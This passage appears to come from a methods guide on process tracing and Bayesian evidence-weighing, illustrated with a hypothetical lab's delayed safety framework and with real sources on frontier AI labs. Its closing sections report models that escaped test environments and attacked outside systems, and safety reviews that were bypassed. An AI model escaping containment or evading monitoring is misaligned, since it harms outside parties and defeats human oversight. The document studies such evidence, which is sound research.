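Suppose the June email from Lab X says only that the company should hold the framework until after the launch. To judge what the email can prove, a researcher should ask who is speaking to whom, for what purpose and in what circumstances, a rule that Beach and Pedersen repeat from George and Bennett.

If the chief executive sent the message to the head of safety as an instruction, after the evaluations had finished, it is a smoking gun for B. If a junior employee in the communications department sent it while planning publicity, it is a straw in the wind, because the employee had no power to delay the framework and may only have wanted to stop two announcements from competing for attention. If an engineer on the safety team wrote it to a friend as a sarcastic guess at the managers' thinking, it is evidence of distrust inside the company, but only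 weak evidence of the managers' motives.

Even the chief executive's email is ambiguous without its context. If the head of safety had reported that morning that the evaluations would run until October, the email's reference to holding the framework until after the launch would only describe the new schedule, and the email would fit A at least as well as B.

Collier's example of the same difficulty is an unusual surgical knife that the investigators find with Straker's body. If a horse trainer would have no innocent reason to carry such a knife, it is a smoking gun for the explanation that he meant to injure the horse. If carrying it is only somewhat odd, it is a straw in the wind. Historians have a similar dispute about the Kaiser's meeting with his military leaders in December 1912. Some followers of the historian Fritz Fischer treat the warlike talk there as a smoking gun for a plot by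 the German elite to start a major war. Critics reply that the Kaiser often vented his feelings by saying things he did not mean. The two sides can agree on what was said and still disagree about what kind of evidence it is.

*Archives and Inference* (Darnton, 2018) quotes George and Bennett's warning that the scope for misreading the significance of archival documents is "enormous". Researchers can reduce this risk by writing down the assumption each test relies on, as in "smoking gun, if the author could decide the publication date". Another researcher can then check the assumption against an organisation chart or earlier emails.

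### Common mistakes

The most damaging mistake is to treat a missing document as a failed hoop test when nobody could have expected to find it. Some historians argue that American leaders conspired to start the Spanish-American War of 1898 in order to seize the Philippines. Their critics point out that no known diary, private letter or official archive mentions a conspiracy. Defenders answer that good conspirators leave no records. As Van Evera observes, the two sides disagree about how certain it is that a conspiracy would have left written records, and the lack of records can't settle that disagreement.

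Gonzalez-Ocantos and LaPorte (2021), in *Process Tracing and the Problem of Missing Data*, recommend working out how the people involved would have decided whether to leave traces of their actions and motives. If B is true, the managers of Lab X had good reason not to write down that they were holding back a safety policy to protect a launch. The lack of a written order is then roughly what B predicts, so it counts very little against B. But it doesn't support B either, so B's supporters have to find evidence of something else that B predicts.

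The lack of a record can be strong evidence that an event didn't happen if someone had every reason to record it. Suppose Lab X's engineers log every evaluation that overruns, and the researcher has the complete log, which lists no overruns between April and November. A would then fail a hoop test. The lack of a recorded order to hold the framework is weaker evidence, because no one was supposed to keep a record of such orders.

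It is also a mistake to choose between explanations by counting straws. A researcher might find seven signs that managers wanted the product first and three that the evaluations were late, and conclude from the totals that B is right. Several straws can add up to strong support, as both Collier and Mahoney say, because a false explanation may pass one weak test by luck but is unlikely to pass many. This holds only if the straws are independent. If three newspapers report that the managers were impatient and all three rely on the same former employee, their reports count as one straw. The managers' bonuses and a transfer of engineers to the product team also overlap, since both may show only that the launch mattered to the company.

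Straw-in-the-wind evidence also varies in strength, and one strong piece of evidence can outweigh many weak ones. If the results that Lab X needed for its thresholds arrived on 20 October, that fact matters more than a dozen anecdotes about impatient managers. Fairfield argues more generally that evidence should be judged by how decisive it is, not by how much of it there is. Researchers can combine evidence of different strengths by expressing it as probabilities.

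Researchers also mistake evidence that is consistent with a hypothesis for evidence that supports it. Fairfield and Charman illustrate the difference with a murder in which the police find suspect A's glove at the scene. If the only other suspect is a stranger to A, the glove is strong evidence of A's guilt, because a stranger is unlikely to have had it. If the other suspect is A's bitter former spouse, who could have planted the glove, the evidence is much weaker. The glove is consistent with A's guilt in both cases, but it supports that conclusion only to the extent that finding it there would be surprising if someone else were the murderer.

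Evidence can be consistent with an explanation and still count against it. Suppose Lab X's published framework relies throughout on evaluation results from late October. That is possible under B, since the staff could have kept improving a document that the managers had held back. But A leads us to expect such results, so finding them should shift belief towards A. The order of events, with the product in September and the framework in November, is also consistent with B, and a hostile press report might present it as proof. But the same order would be unsurprising if the evaluations had overrun.

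## Weighing the evidence with probabilities

When an email favours one explanation and a public statement favours another, Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, combines them on a single scale. It is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 3:1 for B over A mean that a researcher thinks B three times as probable as A. The rule is:

> posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the researcher considers the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if B is true, divided by its probability if A is true. In symbols, with the upright bar read as "given":

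> P(B | E) / P(A | E) = P(B) / P(A) × P(E | B) / P(E | A)

A ratio above 1 favours B, a ratio below 1 favours A, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Fairfield and Charman advise researchers to estimate the ratio by imagining that B is true and asking how surprising the evidence would be, then doing the same for A.

The prior odds are harder to justify. Fairfield and Charman suggest giving every explanation the same prior probability, choosing priors that reflect what is already known, or repeating the analysis with several priors. A researcher can also publish only the likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own priors. Researchers should list all the explanations first, and start again if they later think of another.

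### The four tests on a plane

The four tests can be drawn as regions of a square. The probability of the evidence under A runs along the bottom from 0 to 1, and its probability under B runs up the side. Evidence falls on the top edge if B makes it certain, and on the left edge if A makes it impossible. Collier originally split each dimension into yes and no, but added a note in 2019 crediting political scientists Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs with a way to treat both as continuous.

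These example points show what each test of B does to the odds:

| Test of B | Probability if B is true | Probability if A is true | Odds multiplied by, if found | Odds multiplied by, if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 0.99 | 0.60 | 1.65 | 0.025 |
| Smoking gun | 0.20 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.81 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 | 0.01 |

The last column uses the probabilities of not finding the evidence. For the smoking gun, these are 0.80 under B and 0.99 under A, and dividing the first by the second gives 0.81.

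Evidence on the diagonal from bottom left to top right is equally probable under both explanations, so it can't help choose between them. All points on a straight line through the bottom-left corner have the same likelihood ratio. For example, evidence with a probability of 0.80 under B and 0.04 under the other explanation multiplies the odds of B by 20, as the smoking gun in the table does. But failing to find this evidence would multiply the odds by about 0.21, which is strong evidence against B.

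The plane also shows how loosely people use the names of the tests. In one of Andrew Bennett's illustrations of a smoking gun, the evidence has a probability of 0.20 if the hypothesis is true and 0.05 if it is false. This evidence multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by only four, which Fairfield and Charman consider too weak to be called a smoking gun.

### Lab X in numbers

In the example of Lab X, the framework was late either because evaluations overran (explanation A) or because managers put a product launch first (explanation B). Assume for now that exactly one explanation is true and that the prior odds are 1:1. The researcher has three pieces of evidence.

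The first piece of evidence is that the lab moved its publication date just after a competitor's launch. Under B, the launch would have made the managers more anxious to get their own product out, so this timing has a probability of 0.30. Under A, the staff could have admitted the overrun at any time, so the timing has a probability of 0.10.

The second is an internal email in which the chief executive orders the delay without giving a reason. Executives often give such orders in person, so even under B the probability of finding such an email is only 0.20. Under A it is 0.01, because nobody needs to order a delay that late evaluations are already causing.

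Finally, the company said publicly that the framework needed more testing. The probability of this statement is 0.90 under A and 0.80 under B, since managers who had delayed a safety policy for commercial reasons would very likely say the same.

| Evidence | If B is true | If A is true | Likelihood ratio | Odds for B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date moved after competitor's launch | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
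| Email ordering the delay | 0.20 | 0.01 | 20 | 3 × 20 = 60 |
| Statement citing testing | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 60 × 0.89 = 53 |

A probability equals the odds divided by the odds plus one. Odds of 53 to 1 give 53 / 54, so B is now about 98% probable.

Lab X's own explanation barely changes the result, because the company would probably have offered it whether A or B were true. Fairfield and Charman recommend treating the fact that a source made a statement as the evidence, and leaving open whether the statement is true. Beach and Pedersen instead estimate a source's accuracy separately, before comparing explanations. Fairfield and Charman object that accuracy usually depends on which explanation is right. Lab X's statement is accurate if A is true and misleading if B is, however honest the company generally is.

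If the researcher searches all the relevant messages and finds no such email, the second ratio becomes 0.80 / 0.99, or 0.81. The calculation is then 3 × 0.81 × 0.89 = 2.15, which makes B about 68% probable. The other two pieces of evidence alone would make B about 73% probable, so the failed search lowers the probability by only about five points, and a failed partial search would lower it less.

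The 98% also depends on the probability initially given to B. Someone who started at 10%, or odds of 1:9, would end at about 86%, or odds of 5.9:1. They would still agree that the evidence had multiplied the odds of B relative to A by 53.

Leaving out an explanation can distort the result more than a disputed prior does. Suppose there is a third explanation, C, in which the chief executive ordered the delay because a government department had asked to comment on the framework first. All three explanations have equal priors. The email and the statement are as probable under C as under B, but the date change is only as probable as it is under A. Multiplying the probabilities of the three pieces of evidence gives 0.048 for B, 0.016 for C and 0.0009 for A, so the probability of B is 74%. The odds of B against A haven't changed, but the earlier figure of 98% was correct only if A and B were the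 only possible explanations.

### Evidence that overlaps

Multiplying the three ratios assumed that the pieces of evidence were independent of one another under both A and B. That assumption fails if the chief executive's email caused the date change, because staff ordered to delay publication will move the date whatever the reason for the order. Once the researcher knows about the email, the date change is equally probable under A and B, so its ratio is 1.

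The calculation is then 1 × 20 × 0.89 = 17.8, and the probability of B falls from about 98% to about 95%. Using the factor of 3 as well would count the same order of events twice. If the email's timing, soon after the competitor's launch, is informative, the researcher should account for it when estimating the probabilities of the email.

The general rule is that each new probability has to take the evidence already used into account. For two pieces of evidence:

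> P(E1 and E2 | B) = P(E1 | B) × P(E2 | B and E1)

The order in which the researcher considers the two pieces of evidence does not affect the result. If the researcher starts with the date change, it multiplies the odds by 3, and the email then multiplies them by only 20 / 3, or about 6.7. Together they still multiply the odds by 20.

Two pieces of evidence can overlap even when neither caused the other. Fairfield and Charman give the example of an urn containing two red marbles and one black. Someone draws a marble and puts it aside without looking at it, then draws a second one, which is black. The first marble must be red, although the second draw can't have affected it. Similarly, an interview in December can't have caused a newspaper story the previous May, but a researcher who has heard the interview will be less surprised to find the story, because the interviewee may have read it.

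Dependence between pieces of evidence is difficult to judge. It can be strong under one explanation and absent under another, and it can make evidence more or less probable. Fairfield and Charman admit that it may be impossible to allow for every connection.

### The decibel scale and the Chilean tax reform

Fairfield and Charman prefer to express likelihood ratios in decibels, the unit for the loudness of sound:

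> weight of evidence = 10 × log10(likelihood ratio)

A ratio of 10 is 10 decibels, a ratio of 100 is 20, and a ratio of 1,000 is 30. Multiplying ratios is equivalent to adding their decibels, so in the original calculation Lab X's three pieces of evidence total 4.8 + 13.0 − 0.5 = 17.3 decibels in favour of B.

The comparison with sound is meant to help people judge very large and very small ratios. People perceive loudness roughly logarithmically, and Fairfield and Charman argue that the same kind of scale suits degrees of belief. In acoustics, a change of 3 decibels is barely noticeable, and an increase of 10 decibels makes a sound seem about twice as loud. They suggest treating evidence as decisive at 30 decibels, about the difference between a quiet bedroom and a conversation. By that standard, the evidence about Lab X isn't decisive, even though it makes B 98% probable.

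They tried the method on a case Fairfield had already analysed with the four tests, Chile's abolition of a tax subsidy for shareholders in 2005. The beneficiaries belonged to the richest 0.5% of the population, and the right-wing opposition, which had a senate majority, had long protected them. During that year's presidential campaign, the opposition candidate, Joaquín Lavín, blamed the government for inequality. President Lagos challenged the opposition to help abolish the subsidy within 24 hours, and it gave in. Fairfield argued that the appeal to fairness had made refusing too politically damaging in a close race. According to Fairfield, one reviewer of the original article dismissed the case evidence as anecdotal, and another thought there was too little of it.

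The reanalysis compares this explanation with three rivals. Chile's stable institutions may have encouraged the parties to cooperate. The opposition may simply have followed the interests of the median voter, the one in the middle of the electorate. Or its wealthy supporters may have had less to lose by 2005, since a reform in 1998 had closed the subsidy to newcomers. The table gives the weight of each piece of evidence, in decibels, in favour of the appeal to fairness over each rival:

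| Evidence | Institutions | Median voter | Less to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right had blocked the same change repeatedly since 1990 | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| Government sources credited the president's appeal | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Earlier talks with business had failed | 26 | 26 | 30 |
| An adviser to the right said its legislators feared losing votes | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| A newspaper reported that Lavín's advisers saw an electoral trap | 30 | 20 | 30 |
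| A right-wing deputy said the party gave in to protect its candidate | 30 | 29 | 30 |
| Total | 156 | 115 | 133 |

Fairfield and Charman first estimated how probable each piece of evidence was under the explanation that fitted it best, then judged how much less probable it was under the others. They gave the deputy's admission a probability of only 5% even if Fairfield's explanation was right, because politicians seldom admit to being cornered. But they thought it a thousand times less probable if institutions had produced the agreement, so it counts for 30 decibels.

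Comparing specific rival explanations also changed which evidence counted as strong. Fairfield had originally treated the government sources as strong support and the earlier failures as weak support, but the new analysis reversed this. Government sources had a reason to praise the president whatever had happened, whereas repeated obstruction by the right is very hard to explain if institutions encourage cooperation.

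A sceptical reader who initially gave Fairfield's explanation a probability of 0.0003% would reach 97% after the first four pieces of evidence. Fairfield and Charman also tried making most of the ratios fifty times weaker. With the three rivals equally probable at the start, the explanation still ended up more probable than its rivals unless the prior odds against it exceeded about 10,000 to one.

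The totals are much less credible than the ranking. The smallest, 115 decibels, corresponds to odds of about 300 billion to one, and nobody can be that sure of a political party's motives. The figure depends on the assumption that exactly one of the four explanations is true. Fairfield and Charman acknowledge that the appeal and the declining value of the subsidy might have worked together.

They also repeated the exercise with the evidence in a different order, which should have given the same answer. At first, the two sets of probabilities for the evidence as a whole differed by several orders of magnitude under some explanations. They then adjusted both sets until they matched. The match shows that their final numbers are consistent, but the initial gap is better evidence of how reliably people can estimate such probabilities, even when one of them did the fieldwork.

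### Deriving the probabilities from a causal model

Humphreys and Jacobs (2015) first specify how the suspected cause could affect the outcome, so that they don't have to guess each likelihood separately. They divide cases into four types: the cause would produce the outcome, the cause would prevent it, the outcome would happen with or without the cause, or the outcome would not happen either way. At Lab X, the launch was planned and the delay happened, so only two types remain: either the launch caused the delay, or the framework would have been late anyway.

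The probability of a piece of evidence then follows from the model. Suppose that 40% of chief executives in this position would order a delay, that evaluations overrun 30% of the time regardless of such orders, and that either is enough to make the framework late. The launch makes the difference when there is an order and no overrun, which has a probability of 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.28. The framework is also late whenever the evaluations overrun, with a probability of 0.30. The total probability that the framework is late is therefore 0.28 + 0.30 = 0.58. Given that it was late, the probability that the launch made the difference is 0.28 / 0.58, or 48%.

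If the launch made the difference, there must have been an order. If the framework would have been late anyway, there was still a 40% chance of one. Proof of an order therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.40 = 2.5, and raises the probability that the launch made the difference from 48% to 70%. The ratio is far lower than the email's 20 because, in the model, an order and an overrun can occur together.

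A model is useful because all its probabilities come from the same assumptions, which other people can change. However, someone still has to supply the 40% and the 30%. A researcher could estimate them from the records of hundreds of companies, but there are only a few frontier labs. Fairfield and Charman find the four types cumbersome for explaining a single case. They add that the approach then reduces to choosing likelihoods, which is the problem it was supposed to avoid.

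### The dispute over Bayesian process tracing

Zaks (2020), in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, argues that the claimed benefits of Bayesian process tracing exceed what researchers can achieve in practice. One objection is that the method requires a complete list of explanations of which only one can be true, and Zaks considers such cases very rare. In their reply, Bennett, Charman and Fairfield distinguish causes from complete explanations. Two suspects can both have contributed to a murder, but at most one of the explanations "Adam alone", "Bertrand alone" and "Bertrand lured the victim and Adam killed him" can be true.

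Zaks accepted this distinction as useful, but asked how anyone could know the list was complete, or how finely to divide the combinations. Fairfield and Charman had already faced the second problem when they split two possible motives for a president's decision into five explanations, from "predominantly" one to "predominantly" the other. To make the five strictly exclusive, they would have to say where "predominantly" ends and "mostly" begins.

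Zaks then used the murder to test the method. The evidence was a sighting of Adam's car near the scene, a restaurant receipt placing Bertrand elsewhere, and a voicemail in which Bertrand asked the victim to deliver some papers nearby. With equal priors and seemingly cautious likelihoods, the method gave a 92% probability that the two men had plotted the murder together. Zaks found this alarming because nothing in the evidence connected Adam with Bertrand, or either of them directly with the killing.

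The 92% probability of a plot depends on the likelihoods assigned to the voicemail and on the equal priors. The car and the receipt are equally probable whether Adam acted alone or with Bertrand, so only the voicemail distinguishes these explanations. Zaks gave it a probability of 0.60 if there was a plot and 0.05 if Adam acted alone, a ratio of 12. With 0.30 and 0.10 instead, the probability of a plot falls to about 75%. Equal priors also favour the plot, because a conspiracy between two people with no known connection is much less likely to begin with than a murder by one of them. If the prior probability of a plot is only a tenth of that for either man acting alone, the final probability is about 54%, even with Zaks's original likelihoods.

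So using Bayes' rule did not commit anyone to believing in a conspiracy, and writing out the numbers made the doubtful assumptions easy to find. But a researcher could easily have published the 92% figure without checking those assumptions. Defenders of the method expect peer reviewers to catch such errors. Zaks replies that reviewers usually know the subject of a study better than they know Bayesian methods.

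The two sides disagree less about arbitrary numbers and false precision than the dispute suggests. Fairfield and Charman themselves write that there is no clear procedure for turning interviews and documents into exact probabilities, and that numbers may just hide the ambiguity of words. In their experience, a day or two of training is not enough, and students' reasoning may get worse before it improves. Their appendix on the Chilean reform is longer than Fairfield's original article, which also covered three other cases.

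They think the numbers are most useful for finding where people disagree. Two researchers may have different priors, trust a witness to different degrees, or disagree about how surprising one email is, and a calculation shows which of these differences matters. Putting numbers on evidence that clearly favours one explanation adds little. When the evidence is mixed, the numbers help researchers keep track of it, but small changes in them can reverse the result. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, argues that understanding the Bayesian logic also helps researchers who never write down a number, and quotes Humphreys's remark that it makes visible "the judgments we had to be making anyway".

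That is a good reason to publish the likelihood ratios and the assumptions behind them, but a weaker reason to publish a final percentage. Researchers studying a lab's decision may have missed an important rival explanation, and they cannot see most of the internal record. A statement such as "the email multiplies the odds of B over A by roughly 10 to 30" is therefore easier to defend than "B is 98% probable".

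### Whether analysts agree

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how closely independent analysts agree on likelihood ratios for the same process-tracing evidence. The check on the Chilean case compared two attempts by the same pair of researchers. The 2026 paper on Bayes factor ranges covers sensitivity analysis, which can show how much a conclusion depends on its assumptions but not whether other analysts would have made the same assumptions.

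Even modest disagreement between analysts could matter. Suppose a second analyst considers each of Lab X's three pieces of evidence half as favourable to B as the first analyst did. The combined ratio falls from 53 to 6.7, and the probability of B falls from 98% to 87%. If the second analyst instead considers each piece twice as favourable, the probability rises to 99.8%. The odds of B differ by a factor of 64 between the least and most favourable assessments.

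A study of how closely analysts agree would be fairly simple to run. Several analysts would read the same documents and written explanations, estimate each probability without consulting one another, and give their reasons. The spread of their ratios, in decibels, would show how precisely published figures should be stated. The organisers would also need to check whether the analysts disagreed about the evidence itself or about background facts, such as who in the company could set a publication date.

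Language models could produce hundreds of such estimates cheaply, but no published study appears to have tested how well they assign likelihood ratios in process tracing. Getting the same answer from one model a hundred times would show only that the model was consistent, because every run would share the same training and mistakes. Models may also have learned the company's official explanation from press coverage, and so assign high probabilities to what that explanation predicts. A better test would use older decisions whose internal records have since become public. Researchers would give the model only the evidence available before those records were released, with names and dates changed to make the case harder to recognise, and compare its estimates with what the records later showed.

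## Where evidence about lab decisions comes from

In the Lab X example, the chief executive's email changed the odds far more than the company's public statement did. To judge how much a real document should change the odds, a researcher needs to know who wrote it, when, for whom, and what the writer risked by writing something false.

A *contemporaneous record* is a document that someone made while the company was still deciding, such as an email, a draft or meeting minutes. A *retrospective account* is an explanation that a participant or the company gives afterwards. Contemporaneous records are usually better evidence of motive, since their authors don't yet know which reasons they will have to defend. Frontier labs publish very few of them, and outsiders mostly see them after a leak or a lawsuit.

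### Policy texts and their earlier versions

A frontier safety framework is the best evidence of what a company had promised on a given day, but much weaker evidence of why it made those promises, because the company publishes the framework only after the drafting and arguments are over.

A redline, a copy of the new text with every addition and deletion marked, is the quickest way to see what changed in a policy. Anthropic posts redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, but not for version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite that dropped the pause commitment. Researchers have to make that comparison themselves. Software is little help because it would mark nearly every line of a complete rewrite as new, so it is more useful to list each promise in version 2.2, look for its counterpart in version 3.0, and note whether the company kept, weakened, moved or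 dropped it. The contents page of version 3.0 lists an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic was therefore thinking about competitors when it drafted the policy, but that doesn't establish that they were the reason for the rewrite.

A redline can't show what the earlier wording meant. Version 3.0 set a threshold for AI that doubles the rate of progress, and readers pointed out that this could mean either overall progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant progress in capabilities and called the change a clarification. Researchers might become twice as productive without AI advancing twice as fast, so anyone who had assumed the threshold referred to productivity would think Anthropic had raised it. Drafts from February could show which meaning Anthropic originally intended.

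Researchers also need to check the dates on these texts. Anthropic publicly posted its policy on reporting violations and protecting the staff who report them in March 2026, but had released it internally in February. Its public list of *Responsible Scaling Policy* versions can also be out of date. A copy last updated in May ends at version 3.3, but version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

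Archived copies of web pages, such as those in the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, can reveal edits that a company did not announce. In early 2025, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed that Anthropic had removed from its website a list of voluntary commitments it had made under the Biden administration. TechCrunch reported the change, and Anthropic responded that it still stood by the commitments, so the removal was not evidence that it had abandoned them. An archive also dates an edit only to the period between the last copy with the old text and the first copy with the new text. That period may be several weeks, so researchers who expect to study a policy should save their own copies.

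Companies usually explain major revisions in a separate post. Anthropic published its reasons for version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on the day the policy took effect, and wrote that it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years. Even a same-day explanation is retrospective, because the company has already decided by then.

Until recently, a false statement in or about a framework mainly risked a company's reputation. California's Senate Bill 53 now forbids large frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that materially changes its framework must also publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Researchers will have an official reason for each material change, though the company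 still writes it.

### System cards and risk reports

A system card is a document that a lab publishes with a new model to describe the tests, their results and the safeguards. Staff write it around the time of release for customers, outside researchers and regulators. It can show what the company reported finding before the release, but it seldom shows who disagreed or what managers would have done if the results had been worse. Separate announcements about thresholds, such as Anthropic's in November 2026, have the same limits.

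System cards are particularly useful for dating a concern. For example, the cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 already describe Anthropic's growing difficulty in ruling out that its models had crossed a threshold. Both cards came out before version 3.0, so the company can't have thought of this difficulty afterwards to justify the rewrite. However, the cards don't establish that the difficulty caused the rewrite.

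Published reports also show that unpublished ones exist. In February 2026, Anthropic called its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 the "external-facing version", which implies that a fuller internal version exists. In its October 2024 compliance review, it referred to an internal Capability Report that disclosed weaknesses in its tests. A researcher can ask about these documents by name in an interview, and a court can order a company to produce them.

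In that review, the company admitted to more serious lapses than the three-day delay. Some evaluations left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin mentioned in the policy. These admissions are fairly credible because they embarrassed the company and nobody forced it to make them. The company's conclusion that the lapses posed minimal risk is less credible because any company would want to reach it.

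Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) introduced regular Risk Reports covering all of the company's released models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by GovAI, welcomes the gain in transparency but points out that the reports still rely largely on the company's own account.

### Securities filings

A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States has to describe its business and risks in a prospectus. Executives, lawyers, accountants and banks prepare it for investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A false statement in a prospectus usually carries more legal risk than one in a blog post. Investors can sue over a material falsehood or omission in a prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive them, and a deliberate falsehood can be a crime.

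A prospectus can show how much money the company needed, who controlled it, which competitors it saw as threats and how it was using its own models. Anthropic told investors in its 2026 prospectus that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's October 2026 report. Writing code is only part of research, so this figure doesn't contradict a finding that a model falls short of the threshold for automating AI research. But a researcher can compare what the company told investors about its models' usefulness with what it told the public about their danger.

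The risk factors section of a securities filing is easy to overinterpret. Lawyers list almost everything that could go wrong, because omitting a known risk can lead to a lawsuit. A warning that competition might put pressure on safety work would be only weak, "straw-in-the-wind" evidence, since a cautious lawyer would include it even if the company saw no such pressure. A sentence naming a release that the company had postponed, and the revenue it lost as a result, would be much stronger evidence.

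A company usually amends its prospectus several times before the sale, often in response to questions from the SEC, which normally publishes those questions and the company's answers after its review. If a company first described a safety policy as binding and then softened the description, this correspondence might show who had objected.

### Incident reports to state governments

California's Senate Bill 53 requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours. Staff therefore have to write these reports before the company knows how the incident will turn out. Both laws set civil penalties for failing to report.

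The reports will be most useful for showing when a company knew about a problem. If managers say they delayed a release because of an incident, they must have known about the incident before they ordered the delay, and a dated report could confirm that they did. The report won't show whether the incident caused the delay, because a company has to describe the incident but not every decision it made afterwards.

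Outsiders may wait a long time to read the incident reports. California exempts them from its public-records law and plans to publish only anonymised annual summaries, beginning in 2027. The definition of an incident is also narrow. For example, a loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, so a company that lost control of a model in a test but hurt no one would not have to report it on that ground.

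### Interviews and statements by former staff

People who worked at a lab can describe steps in a decision that left no written record, such as a corridor conversation or an objection that nobody wrote down. A researcher who interviews them should ask who attended a meeting, which options were discussed and what happened next, since people remember such details better than they can explain a colleague's motives. Confidentiality agreements may limit what interviewees can say.

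OpenAI fired three safety researchers in autumn 2026 over alleged mishandling of confidential information, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*. The three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, replied with *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. The letter is undated, but they refer to a promise Sam Altman made on 12 September as from "last month", so they must have written it in October.

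They deny breaking the rules in force at the time. Jasmine Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting. She writes that she asked the IT department to remove that access, that the department failed to do so, and that she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. If this is right, OpenAI should have her request to the IT department from before the incident and her message to the executive from minutes after it. Either record would be better evidence than the letter or the company's accusation.

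The three authors know what they did but can only infer why OpenAI fired them, and they have an obvious interest in defending their conduct. Their evidence about the company's rules is more useful. Korbak was the technical contact for an outside evaluator during an incident investigation, and they write that the company was still developing its internal policies at the time. They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a reason to withdraw Altman's September promise to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. If OpenAI does withdraw it, the letter will show that insiders had expected this, but not that the firings were the reason.

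Unnamed sources are harder to assess. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter, who said that some staff had raised concerns about security even before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Anonymity protects the sources from retaliation, but readers cannot check what jobs they held or whether the same people spoke to other newspapers.

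### What *Musk v. Altman* put on record

Court testimony is usually retrospective, but witnesses give it under oath, face questions from the other side and can go to prison for lying. Trials also make contemporaneous records public as exhibits. In April and May 2026, a federal court in Oakland heard Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Musk, who had helped found OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI, claimed that the defendants had abandoned OpenAI's charitable mission in order to enrich insiders.

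The clearest testimony about a safety procedure came from Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI. She testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, as TechCrunch reported in *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026). She did not think the model posed a large risk, but she wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents for more powerful ones.

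This is good evidence that someone bypassed a review, but there is little to show why. Microsoft may have been in a hurry, or its staff may have thought that a limited release didn't need approval. OpenAI may even have known and let it happen. Messages between the two companies could distinguish these explanations. TechCrunch also describes the episode as one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman in November 2023.

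Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described another possible gap in the same procedure. According to AI Directory, she said in a recorded deposition that Altman had told her the legal team had decided a new model did not need to go before the board. She said his statement was untrue. This can be checked, because the lawyers would probably have put such a decision in writing.

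Musk's lawyer Steven Molo made a similar claim, that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. Molo put the claim to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, who answered that no nonprofit board should accept such conduct. Schizer was an expert witness, paid $1,500 an hour, and he answered on the assumption that Molo's facts were right (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). His answer is therefore evidence about how nonprofit boards should behave, not about whether Altman skipped a review. Press reports of a trial can easily obscure this difference, so researchers should check the transcript.

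Campbell also testified that OpenAI had become more focused on products and that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked their predecessors' safety experience. She said the company told her in 2024 that it was dissolving her team, which worked on preparing for highly capable AI. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, testified that the board had doubted whether it could trust what he said. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Ilya Sutskever, another of those directors, had been considering his concerns for about a year before the dismissal. A timeline that begins with the dismissal in November 2023 would miss most of the process.

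The exhibits included private texts from the days after Altman's dismissal. When Altman asked Murati whether things were going well or badly, she replied, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026). Neither was writing for a jury, but the exchange is evidence about a crisis in the company's leadership, not about a safety review.

Both sides had a lot at stake. Musk wanted the court to award tens of billions of dollars in damages, reverse OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, and remove Altman and Brockman. OpenAI argued that Musk was trying to damage a competitor. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman rejected the charge of stealing a charity and testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money OpenAI needed. Under cross-examination, Campbell conceded that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than xAI's, but called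 this a speculative opinion.

The jury found in May that Musk had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted its finding, so the court never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its mission. Even a ruling on that might not have settled whether Altman misled Murati or why Microsoft released a model before its review, because the case was about a charity's purpose and assets. The testimony and exhibits are still useful evidence, but researchers have to weigh them without a verdict on the facts.

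### The emails about monitoring at OpenAI

Two other sources are a newspaper report and a lawsuit by the state of California, both about OpenAI's conduct before and after 2026 incidents in which its models escaped from test environments and attacked outside computer systems.

In September, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) described emails two employees had sent to top executives months before the incidents. The employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time.

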